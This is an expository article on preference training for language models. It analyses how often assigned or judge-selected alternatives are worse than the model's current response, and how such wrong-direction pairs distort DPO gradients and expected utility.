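# Preference Learning When No Alternative Beats the Model's Current Response

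## What preference training assumes about the alternative response

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, after the model has learned to produce text and follow instructions. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Very often, one response is the model's own and the other is an alternative that a person or another model wrote to improve on it.

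Suppose a model summarizes a news article, and a careful reader would rate the draft 8 out of 10. The pipeline samples five alternative summaries, which the same reader would rate 7, 6, 6, 5 and 3. A scoring model ranks the five correctly, and the pipeline stores the 7 as chosen and the original 8 as rejected. The mistake is in this last step, which assumes that the best of the five alternatives is better than the draft. Training on the pair then moves the model toward the worse summary.

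The model in training is the *policy*, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the draft is its *current response*. The true quality of a response is its *utility*, $u(x,y)$. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, let utility stand for human preference or any other function that a developer wants to raise. A real training pipeline has labels but no direct access to utility, so nothing in the data marks a *wrong-direction pair*, in which the chosen response has lower utility than the rejected one.

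Responses sampled from the policy are *on-policy* data, and responses from any other source (a person, another model, an old dataset) are *off-policy*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard recipe that starts with on-policy data, in which two responses are sampled from the model and people label the better one. The paper adds that practitioners would rather reuse public preference datasets than gather new ones, and the responses in those datasets may come from any source.

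### From a label to a change in the model

Most preference methods rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "wins against". Equal scores give a win probability of 0.5, and a one-point lead gives 0.73. Because only score differences matter, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, so A must beat C with probability 0.778 (odds of 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 to 1). Real preferences may not follow this multiplication rule.

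The model allows for wrong labels. When the better response scores one point higher, the worse one still wins 27% of comparisons. These errors are common when the scores are close and rare when they are far apart. But when a pipeline only assumes which response is better, the label can be wrong no matter how large the gap is.

A *reward model* is a network that learns such scores from labelled pairs, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning then steers the policy toward high scores, with a penalty for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the policy $\pi_r$ that solves the penalised problem for a reward $r$,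 and rearrange its formula to get the reward back:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. What remains is the *implicit reward*, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. It is positive for a response that has become more probable since training began and negative for one that has become less so. The DPO loss for one pair is

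$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose we train on the two summaries with $\beta = 0.1$. Before the first step, the policy and the reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Some steps later, the log-probability of the 7-point summary (chosen) has risen from −120 to −115, and that of the 8-point draft (rejected) has fallen from −110 to −120. The implicit rewards are now $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ and $0.1 \times (-10) = -1.0$. Their difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.82, so the loss has dropped to 0.20, which is good progress by the training objective. If the label had been correct, the same change in the policy would have raised the loss to 1.70.

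The loss does not measure the utility of either response. Its gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks against their label, so whether the update improves the model depends on where the label came from.

### Judged and assigned labels

Zhang and Ranganath break preference data into four parts: a distribution of prompts, two sources of responses, and a "preference classifier" that gives the probability that one response beats the other. Developers pick the prompts and the sources, but they cannot specify the classifier, which depends on the setting where they collect the preferences.

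A *judged label* comes from that classifier. A judge (a person, a reward model or another language model) compares or scores the two responses, and the label can be wrong only if the judge errs. An *assigned label* doesn't use the classifier. The pipeline ranks the two responses by where they came from, so the label is wrong whenever the response from the higher-ranked source isn't better, however good the judges elsewhere in the pipeline are.

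| Pipeline | Chosen | Rejected | What settles the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| User edits | The user's edited text | The model's draft | Assumption that people edit to improve |
| AI revisions | Another model's rewrite | The model's draft | Assumption that the rewrite improves |
| Human references | A person's answer from a dataset | The model's answer | Assumption that the person wrote better |
| Larger over smaller | The larger model's answer | The smaller model's answer | Assumption that quality follows size |
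| Scored samples | The top-scoring sample | A lower-scoring sample | A judge |

User edits have the most natural argument behind them. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study writing and coding assistants whose users correct a draft because they need the result themselves, and they put the edited text straight into the chosen slot of the DPO loss. A user who likes the draft leaves it alone. That produces a pair of identical texts, whose implicit rewards cancel, so the loss sits at 0.693 whatever the policy does and the pair teaches nothing. The dangerous pairs come from users who change a good draft and leave it worse. (Coactive learning, a theory of learning from corrections, calls the shortfall "slack".)

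Similarly, *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) treats human corrections of machine translations as preferred to the originals. The baseline model, Tower Base, gave the correction a higher average log-probability in only 57.80% of English–German test pairs and 59.49% of English–Russian ones. Before training, then, the model's probabilities were a weak guide to which version was labeled as preferred, so training relies heavily on the label to set the order. The figures do not show that the corrections were bad, because probability does not measure how good a translation is.

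In AI revision, another model edits the response. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, had OpenAI's GPT4-turbo rewrite answers from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make them clearer, more correct and more engaging, and recorded every rewrite as the preferred response. In their example, the rewrite corrects a count of Paris restaurants from two to three and adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. The correction fixes an error, but at least some readers would consider the added remark padding. A second dataset, "Stronger Preferred", uses a fresh answer from GPT4-turbo instead of a revision and labels it as preferred to Llama's.

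Some pipelines produce a response that is meant to be worse and label it the loser. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) treats both improving and deliberately damaging edits as special cases of pairwise comparison. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), a language model answers a slightly altered version of the user's instruction, and that answer becomes the loser for the original instruction. Making a response worse is probably easier than improving it, so these labels may be wrong less often, but constructing a pair this way doesn't verify its label.

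When human reference answers are always labelled as better, the labels become less accurate as the policy improves. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) describes self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) as always taking the chosen answer from a fixed dataset and the rejected one from the previous round's policy, then minimising the DPO loss. The original SPIN paper, *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), notes that fixed human data put a ceiling on the trained model's performance. At that ceiling, the policy's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's, so either answer in a pair is equally likely to be better. SPIN still labels the dataset's answer as chosen, which was mostly right in the first round but is now wrong for half of all untied pairs.

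The larger-over-smaller rule is easy to apply and has held up surprisingly well. Geng and colleagues paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B with answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and always labelled the 3B answer as chosen, though they acknowledged that the 1.5B answer would sometimes be better. When they relabelled the pairs using GPT-4o as the judge, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time. The other 19.5% can't be read as the rule's error rate, because the judge also makes mistakes (they cite an estimate of about 65% for GPT-4's agreement with human annotators).

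*CodePMP* (2024), which applies the rule to code, checked it by comparing the models' abilities. Within one family, the larger model led on every dimension, but results across families were mixed. This supports the rule on average but doesn't show whether it holds for any individual pair. Recent papers still use the rule. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B as its original pairing, and *Olmo 3* (2025) combines size-rule pairs with GPT-judged ones and reports that their gains complement each other.

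The main way to build preference pairs with a judge is to have it score sampled responses. *Anyprefer* (2025) samples five responses from the model being trained, has a judge score them with the help of external tools, and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The accuracy of these labels depends on the judge. In the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), a reward model picked the right response in 87% of chat pairs that were hard to tell apart, while a language-model judge did so in 54%, barely better than guessing.

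Pipelines can also mix judged and assigned labels. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators for tool use choose between two messages, or edit one if both have major problems. Their choice is a judged label, while the label on a pair made of the edit and its original would be assigned. The summary pipeline at the start also mixes them, though less visibly. Its ranking of the five alternatives is judged, but the training data compares the best alternative with the draft, and that label is assigned. Under Anyprefer's rule, the same five summaries would have given a correct pair, 7 over 3.

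There is a precise account of what a model learns from assigned labels. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider chosen responses drawn from one source, $p_+$, and rejected responses drawn independently from another, $p_-$. They prove that the Bradley–Terry score that fits such data is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

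The score measures how much more typical a response is of the chosen source than of the rejected one. An answer twice as likely to come from the human dataset as from the policy scores 0.69, whatever its quality. When the chosen source produces better responses, the score is a reasonable proxy for quality.

Edits break the independence condition, because the edited text depends on the draft, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may then misdescribe the data. Misra and colleagues get around this with an assumption about users. Let $q(y' \mid x,y)$ be the probability that a user turns $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi_\star$ the optimal policy:

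$$\frac{q(y' \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

So users may make a text worse, but the reverse change is always more likely, in proportion to how much better the better text is. Multiplying each $q$ by the probability that the reference policy wrote the starting text gives odds in the Bradley–Terry form again, with score $\log(\pi_\star/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This repair works in theory, but it is hard to check from a deployment log whether real users behave this way, because the log will seldom contain the same edit in both directions.

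### Worse than what?

Papers in this literature use "worse" for three different comparisons. Here, $y_0$ is the current response and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the alternatives to it, called *candidates*.

- A candidate is worse than this one current response: $u(x,y_i) < u(x,y_0)$.
- A candidate is worse than the policy's average response to the prompt: $u(x,y_i) < \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[u(x,y)]$.
- The chosen response is worse than the other member of its pair: $u(x,y_w) < u(x,y_l)$. This is the wrong-direction pair.

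"No alternative beats the current response" compares the alternatives only with $y_0$ and means that $\max_i u(x,y_i) \le u(x,y_0)$, ties included. This condition is easy to confuse with the wrong-direction pair because the two coincide whenever the pipeline puts the current response in the rejected slot, as edits, revisions and references all do. They no longer coincide once the current response leaves that slot. If the policy's summaries of the news article average 6, the 7-point alternative is worse than the draft but better than both the policy's average and the 3-point summary that Anyprefer would pair it with. A training method that measures responses against the average would reinforce the 7-point summary, while one that measures them against the draft would discourage it.

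D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the converse example, in which the chosen response is worth 8, the rejected one is worth 6, and the policy usually produces 9s. The label is correct, but making the 8 more probable could still harm the policy, and correcting labels would not prevent this. They estimate that about 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, came from models ranked below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the public Chatbot Arena leaderboard. This estimate reflects the models' average strength, so it doesn't show whether a particular winner is better than what Llama would have written for that prompt. It also doesn't measure how many pairs are wrong-direction, because a judge compared each winner with its partner.

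Geng and colleagues' hypothesis requires the chosen response to be better than the rejected one, $u(x,y_w) > u(x,y_l)$, but no better than what the model being trained can already produce. In one of their datasets, the chosen responses come from a model that scores 11.4 points lower on average across eleven benchmarks than the model being trained. Nearly all of these responses might be worse than the current response of the model being trained, yet in most pairs the chosen response could still be better than the rejected one.

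## How often no alternative beats the current response, and how often a judge misses it

Whether any candidate beats the current response depends on how many candidates the pipeline collects, and on how good the current response already is compared with what their source usually produces. Let $q$ be the probability that one random candidate fails to beat the current response:

$$q = P\big(u(x,Y) \le u(x,y_0)\big)$$

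The current response is then at quantile $q$ of the candidates' distribution. At $q = 0.9$, nine in ten candidates are no better than the current response. If the pipeline draws $N$ candidates independently, the probability that none of them beats the current response is $q^N$.

| Quantile of the current response | 1 candidate | 5 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | almost 0% |
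| 0.9 | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Five candidates are far too few when the current response is good for the source. To bring the chance that no candidate beats the current response below 5%, a pipeline needs 5 candidates if that response is at the source's median, 29 if it is at the 0.9 quantile and 299 if it is at the 0.99 quantile.

Developers rarely know $q$ for an individual response, but symmetry gives the average in one common case. Suppose the same model writes the draft and the $N$ candidates, using the same prompt and settings. Before anyone reads them, the $N+1$ responses are exchangeable, meaning that each has the same chance of being the best. Ignoring ties, the draft is therefore the best with probability $1/(N+1)$. Averaging $q^N$ over all quantiles gives the same answer:

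$$\int_0^1 q^N \, dq = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

For the news-summary pipeline, which has five alternatives, this comes to one prompt in six. A pipeline that always stores the best of five fresh samples as chosen and the draft as rejected therefore labels the worse response as chosen in about 17% of its pairs, even if it ranks the five perfectly.

The current response is more likely to be unbeaten when the pipeline has already selected it from several samples. If it is the best of $k$ samples, none of $N$ new candidates beats it when the best of all $k+N$ samples is among the first $k$, which has probability $k/(k+N)$. The best of 5 samples remains the best after 5 new ones half the time, and the best of 16 remains the best after 4 new ones 80% of the time. These figures assume that the first selection found the true best. If that selection was noisy, the current response is weaker and easier to beat.

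Real candidates are seldom independent, and dependence usually makes $q^N$ too low. If a reviser produces five near-copies of the same rewrite, they succeed or fail together, so a median response goes unbeaten close to 50% of the time instead of 3%. Averaging the quantile over prompts also makes the estimate too low. Suppose the policy's response is at the 0.5 quantile on half the prompts and at 0.99 on the other half. The average quantile is 0.745, which would give a failure rate of 23% with five candidates. The actual rate is 49%, and nearly all of it comes from the prompts that the policy already handles well.

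This arithmetic also explains why the problem grows during training if the candidates come from a fixed source, such as an old dataset, a human reference or a reviser that nobody updates. Suppose the utilities of the candidates and of the policy's responses are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. When the two averages are equal, all five candidates fail to beat the policy's response 17% of the time. This rises to 45% when the policy's average has improved by one standard deviation, and to 76% when it has improved by two. Fresh samples from the policy improve along with it, so the rate at which all $N$ fail stays at $1/(N+1)$.

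### Measured rates

Published figures approximate this quantity but don't measure it exactly. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' 80% estimate for UltraFeedback, based on the models' leaderboard ratings, probably overstates the share of prompts on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have written something better than the winning answer. A model rated 100 points lower should still win about 36% of comparisons, and each winner had already beaten at least one competing answer, so it was probably better than its model's usual answers. The actual share for Llama may therefore be well below 80%, though it would be higher for a stronger policy trained on the same dataset.

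*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) gave an early measurement on individual examples, in translation. It compared human reference translations with the output of GPT-4 and of ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, on 2,009 sentences from the FLORES-200 dataset for each of ten language directions. Two automatic metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored every translation against the source text without using the reference. The table gives the share of sentences on which the model's translation scored above the human one.

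| Model | Direction | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | Into English | 73% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | Into English | 79% | 54% |
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | Out of English | 42% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | Out of English | 49% | 38% |

Because the reference is the only alternative ($N = 1$), these are the rates at which no alternative beats the current response, and counting ties would raise them. If the metrics are right, a pipeline that always labelled the reference as chosen would have been wrong on most sentences translated into English and on more than a third of those translated out of English. The two metrics differ by up to 25 points on the same translations, which gives a fair idea of how uncertain the figures are. No person checked these win rates, but earlier work found that both metrics correlate highly with human judgment.

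A higher average score doesn't mean that a system beats the reference more often. In the same results, for translation into English, GPT-4 had a higher mean XCOMET score than ALMA (94.66 against 92.68) but beat the reference on fewer sentences.

That caution applies to OpenAI's HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades answers on 48,000 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve the answers of September 2024 models by editing them, but physicians who wrote without AI help scored lowest of all. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians without their help. For the 2024 models, then, it was right on average to assume that a doctor's edit would improve the draft, but already wrong to assume that a doctor working alone would write a better answer. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, including its own,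 and OpenAI reported that its grades agreed with doctors' grades about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

Edits from real deployments raise a different difficulty, because the editor often knows things the model was never told. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun et al., 2026) examines 30,000 patient encounters in which clinicians edited clinical notes drafted by an AI product. It calls an edit "ungrounded" when nothing in the model's input supports it, as when a clinician adds a lab result the model never received. An automatic tagger flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one ungrounded edit. One author reviewed 20 encounters and judged 80% of them to be true positives, which lowers the paper's estimate to 45.6%.

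Because the sample has only 20 items, the 95% interval around 80% runs from about 58% to 92%. The estimate could therefore lie anywhere between 33% and 52%, before counting any notes the tagger missed. More importantly, ungrounded content can be correct. A doctor who adds a missing lab result probably makes the note better for the patient, but the edited note may still be a worse training target than the draft, because the model could have produced that result only by inventing it. Utility depends on the prompt as well as the response, and here the clinician and the model were effectively answering different prompts. One edited note can also correct a real error in one line and add an unsupported fact in the next, so a single label for the whole note would be partly wrong.

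To test how such edits affect training, Jeong and colleagues built a semi-synthetic dataset of hospital discharge summaries. Three small open models wrote drafts from patients' earlier notes, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what a clinician had written for the same patient. Fine-tuning the small models on the raw edits brought their summaries closer to the clinicians' versions but made them less faithful to the patients' records. On a five-point accuracy scale, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 3.39 to 1.94 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 2.92 to 1.95, while Gemma-3-4B-IT fell only from 2.32 to 2.14.

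Undoing the ungrounded edits before training kept much of the gain and avoided most of the damage. In eight of ten admissions, nurse practitioners rated the untrained model's summaries as better grounded than those of the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits matched or beat the untrained one in nine. The tagger that filtered the edits agreed with clinicians on only 78% of 150 edits to Gemma's drafts. All the training was supervised fine-tuning on the edited text alone, so preference pairs built from the same edits could do more or less damage.

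A model's second attempt is the easiest alternative to obtain, and it often fails to beat the first. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took conversations in which a user seemed dissatisfied with a reply, and used a reward model to compare that reply with the model's next one. The second reply scored higher 58% of the time in conversations from LMSYS, a site where people try out and rank chatbots, and 74% of the time in WildChat, a log of everyday use of 2023 GPT models. These conditions favoured the second reply, because the user had complained about the first and explained what to fix.

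Those figures come from a reward model that was given the complaint. When it was given only the user's original request, the LMSYS win rate fell to 25%. That lower rate applies to a pipeline that files both replies under the original request, so three pairs in four would have the wrong order. The effect remained when a much stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the revisions. Its revisions, which took the complaint into account, beat the original replies 89% of the time when the complaint was included in the judging and 61% when it was left out.

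Liu and colleagues' rates are rough. In fully annotated conversations, their feedback detector was correct for about 61% of the messages it flagged, so some of the "complaints" were probably ordinary follow-up questions. Vicuna-13B, a model from 2023, wrote the replies in most of the LMSYS conversations. Current models may revise better, but their first replies may also be harder to improve.

### What selection does to noisy scores

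A pipeline can have a judge score the candidates alongside the current response, and keep the current response if it scores highest. This check would be reliable if scores were exact, but with noisy scores it fails more often as the number of candidates grows.

Suppose every candidate is exactly one unit worse than the current response, and the judge adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 to each score. With one candidate, the difference between the two scores has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the candidate wrongly wins 24% of the time. With $N$ candidates, at least one scores above the current response with probability

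$$1 - \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\Phi(Z + 1)^N\big]$$

where $Z$ is the noise in the current response's score and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 55% for five candidates, 64% for eight and 75% for sixteen, although none of the candidates is any good.

The judge is no worse at scoring eight responses than at scoring one. What changes is that the pipeline now looks only at the top score, and the top score belongs to whichever candidate had the luckiest error. The largest of eight standard normal errors averages 1.42, so the best-scored candidate appears on average to be 0.42 units better than the current response while being one unit worse. (Eight independent 24% risks would add up to 89%. The real figure is lower because all eight candidates face the same score for the current response, and when that score happens to be high it blocks them all.)

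Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives its size for systems that repeatedly replace an incumbent with the best-measured of $K$ proposals. The measured gain overstates the true gain, on average, by

$$(1 - h_w^2)\,\sigma_w \kappa_K + \mathbb{E}[c]$$

Here $\sigma_w$ is the spread of the measured gains, $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, and $h_w^2$ is the share of the spread that reflects real differences between proposals. The last term is zero when the system measures the proposals on fresh data. In the example, all eight candidates are equally bad, so $h_w^2 = 0$ and the overstatement is the full 1.42. If the candidates differed widely and the judge measured them well, $h_w^2$ would be close to 1 and the overstatement would almost disappear. Selection is therefore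 most misleading when the candidates are about equally good, as five rewrites by the same reviser may well be.

Keeping only the candidates that appear to be improvements introduces a bias even when there is just one candidate. The same paper considers a proposal whose true effect is $-e$, measured with unbiased noise of standard deviation $e$. The system accepts the proposal only when it measures above zero, which happens about 16% of the time. Among accepted proposals, the measurement overstates the effect by $1.53e$ on average, so the system would record an average improvement of about half of $e$ from changes that each made things worse by $e$.

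Scoring each response four times and averaging the scores halves the noise if the errors are independent. The chance of a wrong win then drops from 24% to 8% with one candidate, and from 64% to 31% with eight. Averaging can reduce some of a language-model judge's noise. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings changed with the random seed used in generation.

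Averaging does not remove an error that the candidates share. Suppose the judge overrates long answers and the reviser always lengthens the draft, so that each of the eight candidates scores one unit too high. This cancels their one-unit disadvantage, so all nine responses are equally likely to score highest, and a worse candidate wins eight times out of nine.

The share of accepted candidates that are worse than the current response also depends on how many worse candidates the judge sees. If each single candidate is either one unit better or one unit worse than the current response, the judge, with the original noise, ranks 76% of pairs correctly in both cases. When half of the candidates are worse, 24% of those it accepts are worse. If the policy improves until 90% are worse, the judge wrongly accepts $0.9 \times 0.24 = 0.216$ of all candidates and rightly accepts $0.1 \times 0.76 = 0.076$,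 so 74% of accepted candidates are worse. A judge that was good enough at the start of training can therefore later produce mostly pairs that prefer the worse response, even if its accuracy stays the same. In practice its accuracy probably falls too, since a stronger policy and a good source of candidates will produce more close pairs.

### How accurate judges are on close pairs

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how a judge's accuracy changes with the size of the gap between two responses. He asked GPT-5 which response was better in each of 7,000 pairs and compared its answers with the reference scores supplied with the data. GPT-5 was 94.1% accurate on pairs with large gaps and 66.3% accurate on pairs with small ones, where guessing would have scored 50%.

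A judge's accuracy on single pairs can make a best-of-eight check look much safer than it is. Under the noise model, a judge that is right 66.3% of the time behaves as if the gap were about 0.6 times the noise in each score. If it scores eight candidates that are all worse than the current response by that gap, at least one outscores it about 76% of the time. Even for a judge with 94.1% accuracy, this happens about 25% of the time. These estimates assume independent normal errors, so they are illustrations, not measurements.

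Landesberg's main experiment tested how well a judge selects the best of four responses, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100. Across all prompts and responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference, which many teams would accept. But it picked the best response only 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick, and achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

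The correlation was misleading because it partly reflected GPT-5's ability to tell prompts that every model answers well from prompts that every model answers poorly. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. A candidate and the current response always answer the same prompt, so a judge's overall correlation is a poor measure of its ability to keep a good draft over a worse candidate.

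Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on the 101-point scale and gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs within a prompt, while the reference scores tied on 16.1%. If the pipeline replaces the current response only when a candidate scores strictly higher, a tie leaves the current response in place. But if it breaks ties at random, or takes the first top-scoring response in a list, ties regularly produce wrong-direction pairs.

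Asking the judge to compare the two responses directly cut the tie rate on the 7,000 pairs from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the available improvement it recovered from 21.1% to 61.2%. On pairs where separate scoring had produced a tie but the reference had a preference, direct comparison nearly always picked a winner, and 78.5% of those picks were correct. (The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful response, which somewhat inflate these numbers.) Direct comparison is clearly better for choosing between two candidates, but when the choice is whether to replace a good draft, it introduces errors that the averages don't show. The judge now picks a winner on close pairs it used to call ties, and roughly one in five of those new picks is wrong.

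Other work finds the same weakness in different tasks. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs on classifying responses as accurate. The designs were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the weakest reached 92.7%. On ambiguous items, though, two designs that differed only in the underlying model disagreed 36.5% of the time, and the average accuracy gap between models rose from 1.2 percentage points to 12.7. Long, detailed prompts also cut the judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, with little change in accuracy.

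Judges that are allowed to declare a tie often do so on hard pairs. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had language models decide which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, and found that ties became more common as the passages got closer in quality. When the judges did choose, they were usually right. One Qwen model reached 93% accuracy on one test set, excluding ties, and the weakest judge still exceeded 85%. This behaviour would help a pipeline protect a good draft, at least if the pipeline keeps the draft when the judge declares a tie. The judges' stated confidence would be much less useful, since on one test set Gemma's averaged 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong.

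Scores for single responses make it even harder to tell a good answer from a slightly better one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that chosen responses often received more than 8 out of 10, while two of the judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave even rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. If the scores of good and bad responses differ by only a point or so, ordinary variation between runs is enough to reverse the order of many close pairs. The 8-point draft and 7-point alternative in the news-summary example would be one such pair.

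### Letting annotators reject both responses

Most preference collection has annotators pick the better of two responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, also let annotators reject both. For each pair, three to five people chose a point on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or selected "Neither response is valid". A single vote for the last option removed the pair from the dataset. This strict rule discards some usable pairs but leaves fewer comparisons between two bad answers.

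The scale has no midpoint, so an individual annotator can't declare a tie, but averaging the votes can produce one. The pipeline keeps the three votes that agree most closely, discards the pair if even those differ by more than two points, and otherwise averages the three votes and rounds to the nearest whole number. If two annotators find the second response slightly better (+1 each) and one finds the first slightly better (−1), the average is 0.33, which rounds to zero. Wang and colleagues publish such pairs but exclude them when training reward models. Excluding them guards against the labels most likely to be wrong, since a two-to-one split over a slight difference is weak evidence.

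The number of ties this procedure produces depends partly on who the annotators are. In the general, science and coding parts of the dataset, preferences cluster around "better" in either direction, while in the multilingual part they peak at zero. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the company that supplied the other annotators may have trained them to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, which would make the differences between models smaller. If the first explanation is right, some of the firm preferences in the other parts would be closer to ties than they appear.

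"Neither response is valid" is an absolute judgment about two responses, both written by models from a fixed list of 17. It removes the pair when an annotator finds both invalid. A pair of decent responses stays in the data even if both are worse than what the policy being trained would write, because the annotators never see the policy's response. An annotator comparing the 7-point summary with the 3-point one would rightly choose the 7, without knowing about the draft worth 8. To catch that case, annotators need to see the current response and have the option of keeping it.

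## What a wrong-direction pair does to the model

Suppose the news-summary pair goes into DPO training with its wrong label, the 7-point alternative as chosen and the 8-point draft as rejected. How hard the pair pulls on the policy depends on the *margin*, which is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

$$m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference policy stays fixed during training, so $\theta$ affects the margin only through the policy's own log-probabilities. The chain rule then gives the direction of a gradient-descent step:

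$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, and $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight of the pair. With a margin of 2 against the label ($m = -2$), the weight is 0.88, about seven times the 0.12 it would be with the same margin in the label's favour. Pairs that contradict what the model has learned therefore affect it more than pairs it already fits. This helps when the label corrects a mistake by the model, but does harm when the model is right and the label is wrong.

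"Learned" here means learned since this stage of training began. As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes, every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of one half. This holds even if the model was already far more likely to write the good draft than the worse alternative, so the first wrong-direction pairs have exactly the same weight as the correct ones. The imbalance develops later, as the policy fits the majority of the labels.

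Wrong-direction pairs can supply a large share of the total pull on the policy even when they are a small share of the data. Suppose 10% of a group of similar pairs have the wrong label, and the policy has learned a margin of 2 in the correct direction for the whole group. The wrong pairs contribute $0.1 \times 0.88 = 0.088$ to the total pull and the correct ones contribute $0.9 \times 0.12 = 0.108$, so the wrong pairs supply about 45% of it. The two sides balance at a margin of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, where the policy still prefers the better response. If most of the labels in the group are wrong, the balance point is negative and the policy learns the wrong order.

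Dropping the weight is not a simple fix, since Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of their method without it can cause the language model to degenerate.

### The cost in expected utility

The gradient shows which way the policy moves but not what the move costs. For that, consider a prompt with only three possible responses:

| Response | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 |
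| B | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The policy's expected utility is $0.6 + 0.21 + 0.02 = 0.83$. We give each response an adjustable log-weight, and a softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. That sum cancels in $\log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(y_l)$, so a DPO step raises the log-weight of the chosen response, lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount, and leaves the third unchanged.

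Training on the wrong-direction pair "B over A" until each log-weight has moved by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10 and lowers expected utility to about 0.76. The correct pair, "A over B", would have raised it to about 0.89.

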